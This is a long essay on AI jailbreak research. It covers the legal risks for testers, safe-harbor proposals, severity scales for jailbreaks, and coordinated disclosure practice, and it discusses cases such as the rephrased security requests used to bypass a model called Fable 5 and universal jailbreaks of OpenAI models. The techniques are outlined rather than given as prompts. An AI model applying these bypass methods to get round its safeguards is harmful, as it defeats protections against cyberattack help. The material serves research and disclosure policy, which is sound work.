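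Losing an account matters more in AI research than in some other fields. Anyone can examine a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public, but prominent AI models require an account, and only the user sees the answers. A ban therefore ends a researcher's jailbreak testing and any unrelated work with the same model.

Longpre and colleagues say that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They cite an account by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, one of their co-authors. Midjourney, an image-generation company, banned Southen after he showed that its system could produce near-copies of film stills. His case shows that a company can shut out a critic whose findings embarrass it, but not how often companies ban jailbreakers, because he was looking for copied material and did not need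 a jailbreak to find it.

The threat of a ban can change what people study. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait to see what happens to others before starting, choose milder attacks because these seem less likely to cause trouble, or share findings only with close contacts. Well-connected researchers, particularly those who know people at OpenAI, seem to get into the official access programmes more easily. These observations come from informal discussions among Longpre's team and their colleagues, who have a stake in the matter and did not count abandoned projects. Still, they are the people the threat of a ban would deter, and abandoned projects rarely leave a public record.

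Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, go further and accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. Enforcement is uneven, though. Pliny, for example, was still publicly claiming jailbreaks two years after breaking GPT-4o. Either developers tolerate some prominent rule-breakers or their bans don't work well. A less famous tester can't safely assume she would be treated the same way.

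### The proposal for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. They call these legal and technical protections a safe harbor. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing the researcher's account.

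The technical promise is harder to keep, since a criminal can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests two solutions. Companies could let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts, or they could make that decision themselves and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Delegating the decision would stop a company from favouring researchers who share its views. But universities can be biased too, and an independent jailbreaker with no academic contacts might be no more likely to get their approval than Anthropic's.

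The authors also object to letting a company make the final decision about who is acting in good faith. A company has a conflict of interest when the research makes its product look bad, and a researcher can't rely on a promise if the company can decide after reading her report that she didn't qualify. Anthropic's security policy still gives the company this power. Anthropic will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows its rules, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" over the question.

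Some companies' policies have moved towards the 2024 proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard promise that its customers can adopt (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to support the researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, which could help with account bans, depending on their wording. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. Someone who tests Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, might need promises from both Amazon and Anthropic.

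HackerOne also handles disputes about good faith differently. In guidance on its older safe harbor for security research, it advises companies and researchers to look to common practice in the field. Common practice is a vaguer standard than a company's own ruling, but researchers can appeal to it.

Anthropic's protection for jailbreakers is less clear. An earlier disclosure programme, now closed, carried HackerOne's older safe harbor, according to its listing (Anthropic, 2026). The listing for the current security bounty leaves the field for the new AI safe harbor empty, but includes Anthropic's own promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope, however, so someone who emails one to Anthropic, as the company asks, can't be sure the promise covers them. Anthropic also doesn't promise in the policy to keep their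 account open.

### US anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. It also covers people who deliberately damage a computer by sending code or commands. Companies can sue under the act if they have suffered certain losses.

A customer has permission to log in to a chatbot, but it is less clear whether she loses that permission by breaking the usage policy. The closest guidance comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the information was open to him whatever his motive. By the same reasoning, a customer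 who puts a forbidden question to a public model probably doesn't commit a federal hacking crime.

In *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. A safety classifier might count as a technical barrier, and a prosecutor could argue that a jailbreaker got past it to reach information the developer had closed to her. Her lawyer could reply that a classifier filters newly written text and doesn't block access to stored information. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, but *Van Buren* was about stored records and doesn't settle the question.

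A tester's legal risk increases if the developer has told her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation by continuing after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. A jailbreaker who returns under a false name after a ban could face the same argument.

In 2022 the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety. The policy covers only federal charges, so a company can still sue and a state can prosecute under its own hacking law. The department can also change the policy.

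The policy also fits some kinds of AI research better than others. Getting past a classifier that blocks exploit code looks a lot like finding a security flaw, but testing whether a chatbot produces racist or libellous text doesn't, even if the chatbot's usage policy forbids such text. CyberScoop reports concern that the department's policy may not cover all AI research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told the publication that without further guidance from the department, the industry should do the kind of groundwork that won protection for ordinary security researchers. HackerOne sells services to companies that want testing, so it benefits if more companies authorise it.

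New state laws may not protect researchers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbor for security research done with AI in ten state bills on the most advanced AI models. The bills regulate developers, so they don't directly outlaw a researcher's work. But a Michigan bill, for instance, would require large developers to plan for model-assisted cyberattacks. A developer under that duty may well become quicker to block or ban anyone whose prompts resemble an attack.

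### The 2024 copyright ruling

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, and one already covers some security research. Before the 2024 decision on exemptions, researchers and their supporters asked for another to cover testing AI models for problems such as bias and harmful output.

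The Librarian refused the exemption after the Register concluded that the obstacles researchers described, including account suspensions, came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove them. The refusal left AI researchers without the explicit protection they had wanted, but it did not make jailbreaking a copyright violation. A person who only types prompts can argue that she hasn't broken a lock on the software, since she never gets access to the model's code. Her argument would be weaker if she bypassed a login or extracted the model itself.

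The ruling supports Longpre and colleagues' emphasis on account bans. Even if Congress wrote a perfect exemption for AI researchers, a company could still refuse them as customers.

### Permission by law in Belgium

Since 2023, Belgian law has allowed people to look for security flaws in computer systems located in Belgium without first asking the owner. They must not intend harm, must do no more than they need to demonstrate the flaw, and must promptly report it to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not publish the flaw without the centre's consent.

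A Belgian researcher therefore doesn't depend on a company's opinion of her motives, but she gives up some control over publication in exchange, much as she would in a bounty programme. The law is of limited use to jailbreakers because it doesn't cover models running on American servers. It was also written for conventional security flaws, so a court might not accept that a chatbot's unwanted answer is one.

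### How export controls caught vulnerability reports

Researchers can also run into laws that governments wrote to deal with other people. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members extended it to cover "intrusion software", broadly meaning software that evades or defeats a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. Governments were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive regimes.

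The controls also covered technology for developing intrusion software. To report a serious flaw, a researcher often sends the software's maker an exploit and explains how it works. If the maker was in another country, this arguably counted as exporting that technology, so the researcher might have needed a government licence before reporting the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who later joined the US group that renegotiated the Wassenaar export controls, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that their wording also covered incident response and coordinated defence. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in 2015 but backed away after security companies and researchers protested. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* says this allowed researchers to exchange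 vulnerability information across borders without criminal liability.

The 2017 exemption for disclosure covers communication with people who can fix a flaw or coordinate the fix. A post on X may not qualify, although export rules generally don't restrict published information. A jailbreak prompt probably isn't intrusion software, but an exploit written by the jailbroken model might be. A tester who privately sends such an exploit to a foreign developer is therefore more likely to need the exemption than one who sends only the prompt.

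Moussouris believes the June 2026 directive repeated the mistake of the 2013 controls by hurting defenders without stopping attackers. The comparison is imperfect because the 2013 controls restricted what researchers could send abroad, whereas the directive restricted who could use a model. But both could stop a well-meaning tester from working, whether or not the developer had given permission.

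### Checking whether a test was authorised

The following questions can help to classify a particular test. They concern only the test, not the publication of its result.

1. **Did the developer agree in advance?** Look for a contract, a bounty programme or a safe harbor that covers both the model and this type of jailbreak. If the tester followed its rules, the test was authorised.
2. **If not, does the developer accept such reports from the public?** An address for reporting jailbreaks suggests that the developer tolerates some uninvited testing, but it isn't a promise to leave the tester's account open.
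3. **Had the developer told this tester to stop?** If it had refused permission or closed her account, further testing was forbidden, and she may also have broken anti-hacking law.
4. **Did the test affect anything besides the model's answers?** Without separate permission, breaking into other people's accounts, the developer's servers or a third party's systems is forbidden, even if the jailbreak itself was authorised.
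5. **Which rules applied on the day?** Developers change their terms often. Anthropic's security policy, for example, keeps vulnerabilities that people disclosed before an update under the earlier version.

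## Judging what a jailbreak shows

A tester who gets past a guardrail needs to judge how serious her finding is before she decides whom to tell and how quickly. Many jailbreaks embarrass the developer without endangering anyone. For example, a chatbot that writes obscene song lyrics has broken its developer's rules, but people can write such lyrics without help. Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's threat researchers, who say that the consequences of a jailbreak depend on what the failed safeguard was meant to prevent. An output is dangerous if it makes it easier for someone to do serious harm, and a screenshot is rarely enough to show whether it does.

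### Five checks on a claim

The output has to be correct. Language models can write detailed, confident instructions that don't work, and an exploit that fails to run is of little use to an attacker. A tester can usually check an exploit by running it on an isolated machine against a copy of the flawed software. She can't safely check instructions for making a pathogen by following them, so an expert has to read them in private.

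Correctness is also a matter of degree. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Counting each test as a success or failure gave a success rate of 22.6%, but this missed answers that leaked only part of the forbidden information. People looking at a screenshot are more likely to make the opposite mistake and take a plausible answer for a correct one. For example, a model could have invented some of the system prompt that Pliny posted. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed that the prompt was genuine or complete.

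A tester should also run the prompt many times in new conversations to check that the result repeats, and report the failures too. Reliability matters most for attacks with many steps. If a jailbreak works 80% of the time on each of ten steps, independently, and the attacker gets one try at each, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Retries improve those odds, but each blocked try gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

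The tester then has to find out which safeguard failed. Talking a model out of a polite refusal is much easier than getting a forbidden request past a separate classifier, and Anthropic's dispute with Pliny was largely about this difference. If the plain request triggers a block notice and a reworded one gets a full answer without any notice, the classifier probably missed it. If the model declined in its own words and later complied, the classifier may never have flagged the request. The request may also fall outside what the classifier covers. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud, game cheating or getting round captchas, although separate classifiers block some of these. Getting Fable 5 to help with a captcha is therefore not a test of its cyber classifiers.

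Fourth, the tester should compare the result with what weaker systems can do, by giving the same material and request to older models, open-weight models and ordinary security tools without jailbreaking any of them. If they do equally well, the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing he couldn't get more easily elsewhere. Neither side of the comparison should get more help than the other. For example, a weaker model that finds a flaw only after someone points to the faulty line hasn't matched a model that found it in a million lines of code.

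The last check is how much skilled work an attacker must still do to cause harm. An attacker who knows about a flaw may still have to write an exploit, get into the target's network and avoid detection, and may also have to sort good output from bad. If a jailbroken model lists fifty supposed flaws and three are real, someone with expertise has to find the three, and that person may not have needed the model much. A jailbreak that only experts can use may still be dangerous if it makes them much faster.

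### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), that turns most of these checks into numbers. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the scale as focusing on the outcomes and impact of a jailbreak rather than on whether one is possible.

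The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools he already has | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
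| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

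Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Capability gain is about whether the output would help an expert hacker or only a beginner, while ease of weaponisation is about whether the attacker has to be good at prompting language models. A jailbreak that helps an expert hacker a great deal may take a very skilled prompter to operate, and one that is trivial to use may produce output that helps only beginners.

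The reviewer scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise she adds the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level, which she may raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: a single output is alarming in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak; or the jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses into something worse.

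Anthropic illustrated the scale with real and invented cases. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the two extremes. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A standard database attack of the kind explained in beginners' tutorials is CJS-0. Other examples use Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have given an attacker something no other tool could. If a model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it.

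A rating can therefore fall because other models catch up, even if the developer fixes nothing. That makes sense for a measure of what an attacker gains, but each rating then needs a date. Adding the scores together is harder to defend. Once capability gain is above zero, a technique that barely helps an attacker can still receive a higher rating because it is easy to use and widely known. So the line between no gain and a slight gain matters more than any other in the scheme, and reviewers will often find it hard to draw.

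Anthropic has said much less about what should happen at each level. When it announced the project on 30 June, it specified a response only for the most severe class, which might include a jailbreak that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. For that class, it said it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It said it would use the scale to calibrate its other responses, but did not commit to deadlines for them.

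A few days earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had considered the government's role. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) lists possible responses of increasing strength: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off the public. It also suggests helping likely targets strengthen their defences if a jailbreak gives many more people the skills to attack them. But CNAS doesn't say how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each response, so officials would still have to argue about that if a dispute like the one over Fable 5 happened again.

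### Scoring the Amazon finding

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public description of what Amazon's researchers did. She helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Anthropic privately sent her the research paper and asked for her opinion, so the company under criticism chose its own reviewer. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls.

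Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, the company she runs, says the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to repair the code. They turned the results into scripts that test whether the repairs work, which took several manual steps.

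Moussouris doesn't regard this as a guardrail bypass. Defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers a model's ability to do all three the most valuable thing it offers them. She argued that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, agreed with her that the affair was absurd, but he relied on her description of the paper, so his agreement isn't a second technical review.

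For its own evidence, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models. It says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability, and it names eight: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Its claim about finding the vulnerabilities is a little weaker. It says that "many less capable models" could identify the same ones, and names Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-class model.

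There are good objections to both accounts. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to refuse a wide range of security requests, including many harmless ones. The model refused the direct request, then did much the same work when the researchers rephrased it. That is a jailbreak by any ordinary definition, and Anthropic calls it a bypass. Moussouris's argument that the bypass did little harm is more convincing than her denial that there was one.

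Anthropic's description of the finding as minor is also open to question. Anthropic says the technique reached only probably harmless requests, which it blocks as a safety margin. That fits the flaws the model identified, since weaker models could find them. But Anthropic's July list puts writing exploits in the high-risk class and makes no exception for what weaker models can do, as it does for finding vulnerabilities. The one proof of concept therefore seems to belong in a class that Anthropic meant to block. Moussouris describes the scripts as tests for patches, but a script that checks whether a flaw is gone often has to try to exploit it.

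Another objection is that attackers can use defensive help. A repair shows where the flaw was, and attackers can then target anyone who hasn't installed it. Anthropic accepts that people sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports or by studying a patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit-writing. So calling a request defensive doesn't show that its answer is safe. But here an attacker could have got the same help from Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. The objection would justify restricting all these models or none of them, but the government restricted only Anthropic's two newest.

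The most serious objection to the comparison is that a weaker model may recognise a flaw in a short piece of code already picked out for it, but still be unable to search a large program by itself and find the flaw without raising dozens of false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say how much code each model received, what instructions came with it, or how many attempts and false alarms there were. If the eight models got the faulty code and a hint, their success shows that they could write the demonstration, but not that they could have found the flaw alone.

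Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on flaws they already knew about, which they had either planted or taken from a public catalogue. This is a sensible way to check whether a guardrail fails, but it can't show how much the model can do once the guardrail has failed. Fable 5 had no chance to find a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, so the fact that it didn't find one is weak evidence that the technique couldn't have produced such a discovery. A better test would apply the same technique to code containing difficult flaws that the weaker models miss when they search unaided. Anthropic's account of its review doesn't mention such a test.

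With those doubts in mind, a reviewer could score the capability gain as zero on the published evidence, because every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit and several could find the same flaws. A zero ends the scoring and gives a rating of CJS-0. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on a comparison that Anthropic ran on its own product.

Suppose a sceptical reviewer gives capability gain the lowest score above zero. Breadth would also score above zero, because the technique worked on more than one vulnerability. Ease of weaponisation would probably score low, since the researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability is harder to score. Programmers routinely ask models to repair code, so the technique is effectively public, which would give it the full score. But Amazon reported it in confidence, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero.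 The draft has no rule for choosing between these two scores, and the choice could move the finding to a different level.

Part of Moussouris's defence is also a reason to raise the score. She wrote in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and the draft scale can assign a higher level when there is no quick fix. Anthropic blocked the specific technique within weeks, but this caused more false alarms on ordinary coding. She was therefore wrong that nobody could stop it, but at least partly right about how stopping it would hurt defenders.

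CJS-0 or slightly above seems the fairest rating for what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. It is still unknown what the same technique might have done on harder code.

### Universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models

A universal jailbreak would score much higher on breadth. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, to assist with cyberattacks. The capability gain would depend on what the model produced and whether weaker models could match it. But a jailbreak that gets a leading model to help with many kinds of attack deserves a faster response than one that gets a model to repair known bugs.

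*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's automated attacks had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, since a skilled person may succeed where a fixed set of automated attacks fails. FAR.AI's result is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Its attacks jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, for less than $300.

A skilled team may need only hours to find a universal jailbreak. According to CNAS, UK AISI found one for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, within six hours in April 2026. In January, Anthropic had reported no universal jailbreaks of its defences after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. But the tests covered different systems, and UK AISI had developed a stronger method of attack in February, so the results don't show that OpenAI's safeguards were hundreds of times weaker. The number of hours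 is hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing and which methods they had.

A jailbreak that took six hours of expert work to find may take only minutes to use for anyone who later gets hold of it. The CJS scale therefore scores the difficulty of obtaining a technique separately from the difficulty of using it.

### Critics, rival scales and the position in December 2026

The main published criticism of Anthropic's draft comes from people who have used CVSS for years. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but expects organisations to misuse the scores. CVSS scores don't account for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The article cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US government's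 cybersecurity agency has since stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal bodies.

The same jailbreak can be trivial in a customer-service chatbot and disastrous in an AI agent that controls a company's live systems. The CJS scale doesn't account for what the jailbroken model is connected to. This is a bigger problem for businesses that build on a model than for developers or governments judging a public release, who have to consider the worst plausible user anyway.

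Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies maintaining the scale others use to judge their products. It would prefer an independent maintainer such as OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI weaknesses called AIVSS. The article's writer discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and US government agencies, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

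CNAS proposes four criteria of its own. One of them, depth, separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself. The CJS draft captures this distinction only indirectly. UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, worked well for single answers but unreliably for longer tasks. CNAS also proposes that government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. In June, that would have given officials a comparison that didn't come from Anthropic.

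0DIN, the bug-bounty company that tested Fable 5 on its first day, already had its own scale. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* also cites CVSS as a precedent. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10, with 40% for breadth across companies and models, 30% for flexibility across subjects and 30% for the danger of the output. On the formula alone, a jailbreak that works on every model and every subject could score 7 even if its output were harmless. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN's score could help someone studying how techniques spread, and Anthropic's could help someone deciding whether to withdraw a model, but a headline that gives either score without naming the scale could badly mislead people.

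In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released the first version of another framework for rating attempts to bypass cyber safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS and presents it as a proposal. Its criteria look much like Anthropic's, but it has a better chance of becoming the common standard because several competing developers back it. As of December neither framework was the standard, so a tester who rates her own finding should name the scale and version she used, and give her score and evidence for each criterion so that others can check them.

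## Whom to tell and how long to wait

A tester who finds a serious jailbreak usually tells the developer privately, waits for an agreed period and then publishes. AI researchers took this practice, called coordinated disclosure, from software security. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, describes the practice as repeatedly asking two questions until there is nobody left to tell: what should I do with this information, and who else should know? CERT/CC changed its own answers to these questions after a long argument that jailbreakers and AI developers are now partly repeating.

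### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor, the company that made the software. Later, many reported flaws to CERT/CC, which checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details once there was a fix. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter on computer security, blamed this arrangement for leaving many flaws open for years. CERT/CC wouldn't publish without a fix, so a vendor could prevent publication by never fixing the flaw. Some vendors also threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

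Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure and posted flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. According to Government Technology, the company SecurityFocus often published exploits while still trying to reach the vendor. Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq list, preferred to wait for the vendor's response. He told the magazine that people had long believed CERT/CC knew about flaws and shared them only with the vendors. Under a new policy that took effect on 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) promised to publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

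The best-known attack on full disclosure came a year later from Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center. Worms such as Code Red and Nimda had just done billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code and file names. He argued that administrators don't need such instructions, because they can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works. He also doubted that publication frightened users into protecting themselves. Vendors had released the patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and few people had installed them.

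Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw, work with it until the patch was ready, and then publish only which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He did not want them to stop discussing flaws. The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), a hostile commentary, claimed that large companies and security vendors liked Culp's essay and nearly everyone else hated it.

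Schneier answered with an idea he called the window of exposure, which plots the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn about the flaw, jumps when somebody writes an easy tool to exploit it, and falls after the patch, though never to zero. The aim is to minimize the area under the curve. Secrecy keeps the danger low for a while but may prolong it for years, and an attacker may already know about the flaw. Publication raises the danger but can bring it down sooner, because it embarrasses the vendor into fixing the flaw. In Schneier's experience, vendors dismissed vague warnings as theoretical until somebody published working code.

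Culp compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that there really was a fire.

The worms Culp discusses are better evidence about how much detail to publish than about how long to wait. By his own account, the vendors had already released patches, so a longer embargo wouldn't have stopped the worms. Culp and Schneier were fairly close on timing, since both wanted researchers to tell the vendor first. If the vendor didn't act, Schneier wanted the researcher to announce that she would publish in a few weeks, and then to do it, but Culp gives no answer for this case in his essay.

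Schneier also accepted limits that matter for jailbreaks. He thought it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix them and attackers could do serious harm with them. Some jailbreaks for biological weapons might well meet both conditions.

### The procedure for software today

Two international standards describe what a vendor should do. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports, communicating with the people who send them and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking that a flaw is real to developing, testing and releasing the fix.

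When disclosure goes well, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw, works out which products have it and writes a fix. On a date both sides have agreed, the vendor publishes the fix with an advisory that credits the finder. If CERT/CC is coordinating, it first shares a draft with the vendor, the finder and the companies that build on the vendor's product. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws, so that everyone can identify it.

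The standards leave the number of days to the parties, so finders and coordinators have set their own deadlines. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses 45 days. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing an industry standard or the core of an operating system. Google Project Zero (2019), which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If there is no fix, it publishes on day 90.

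Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been trying out an early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the vendor, the product and the deadline, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed reports sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

CERT/CC sets a fixed deadline, rather than letting each vendor take the time it needs, because researchers who see no reliable route to publication often feel they have to publish by themselves to force the vendor to act, and they may do it carelessly. It says it chose 45 days over 15 or 30 because 45 is already hard for a large organisation, and a shorter limit wouldn't make the fix arrive sooner. A deadline set in advance also spares the finder from judging whether a slow vendor is lazy or honestly struggling.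 The date applies either way, and a vendor that wants more time has to ask for it.

CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats an embargo as a courtesy that the finder or coordinator offers the vendor, unless the two have signed an agreement with different terms. Some AI bounty agreements, by contrast, let the developer decide whether a tester may ever publish.

### What changes for a hosted model

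Most commercial models run on the developer's own servers or a cloud company's. When the developer updates the safeguards, every user gets the new version, so users don't need a month to install a patch. Developers can also work quickly. In June, Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique in less than three weeks. This supports a deadline shorter than Project Zero's 90 days.

It is hard to decide what counts as a fix, because a developer can block one prompt or technique and leave open the whole class of attacks it belongs to. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI and found, in *Security Stress Test*, that a publicly available jailbreak made for the previous DeepSeek model worked on the new one unchanged. Low-skill attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain they tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

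This result is some evidence against Schneier's side of the argument. The jailbreak was already public, and publicity had not produced a fix that lasted into the next model. The result covers only one developer, and others may care more about embarrassment. But a tester shouldn't assume that a developer will fix a vulnerability just because it is public.

Before the embargo ends, a tester should check what the developer has fixed by running the original prompt again, along with several variations she hasn't shared. If the original fails and the variations work, the developer has blocked her wording but not her technique. She should tell the developer this and ask what it plans to do.

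CERT/CC would allow more time for a hard fix, but perfect robustness may be impossible, so waiting until a class of attack is fixed could mean waiting forever. Project Zero's early notice is a helpful model for such cases. The tester can announce on time that she reported a jailbreak of a named model on a certain date, and keep the technique to herself for longer. Attackers learn very little from the announcement, since they already know that most models have jailbreaks, and the public learns less than it would about ordinary software for the same reason. The announcement is mainly useful for letting outsiders track how much time has passed since the report.

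Jailbreaks have no disclosure deadline as well established as the 45 and 90 days used in software. For a jailbreak of a single hosted model, 45 days seems a sensible default, because it's more than twice as long as Anthropic needed in June. But that case involved one narrow technique and had the whole company's attention, and a universal jailbreak could take longer. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint project with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, looks at how far cyber security methods can carry over to generative AI. Deadlines carry over quite well, but it can't be assumed that a patch fully resolves the problem.

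### One technique, several developers

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models and the tester tells only one company before publishing, she has given the others no warning.

Software has had this problem for decades. In October 2001, researchers at Oulu University in Finland found flaws in how products handled SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. According to Crypto-Gram, the flaws affected hundreds of products, including operating systems and digital cameras, and the researchers initially decided not to publish. CERT/CC issued a public advisory in February 2002, about four months after the discovery and well past its own 45-day disclosure period.

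CERT/CC recommends considering a shorter embargo when more companies are involved, even though the slowest needs time, because the chance of a leak grows dramatically as more people learn the secret. If one company insists on publishing sooner than the rest, CERT/CC suggests either shortening the embargo for everyone or telling that company later, so that all the embargoes end together. Not telling that company until publication is nearly always the worst choice.

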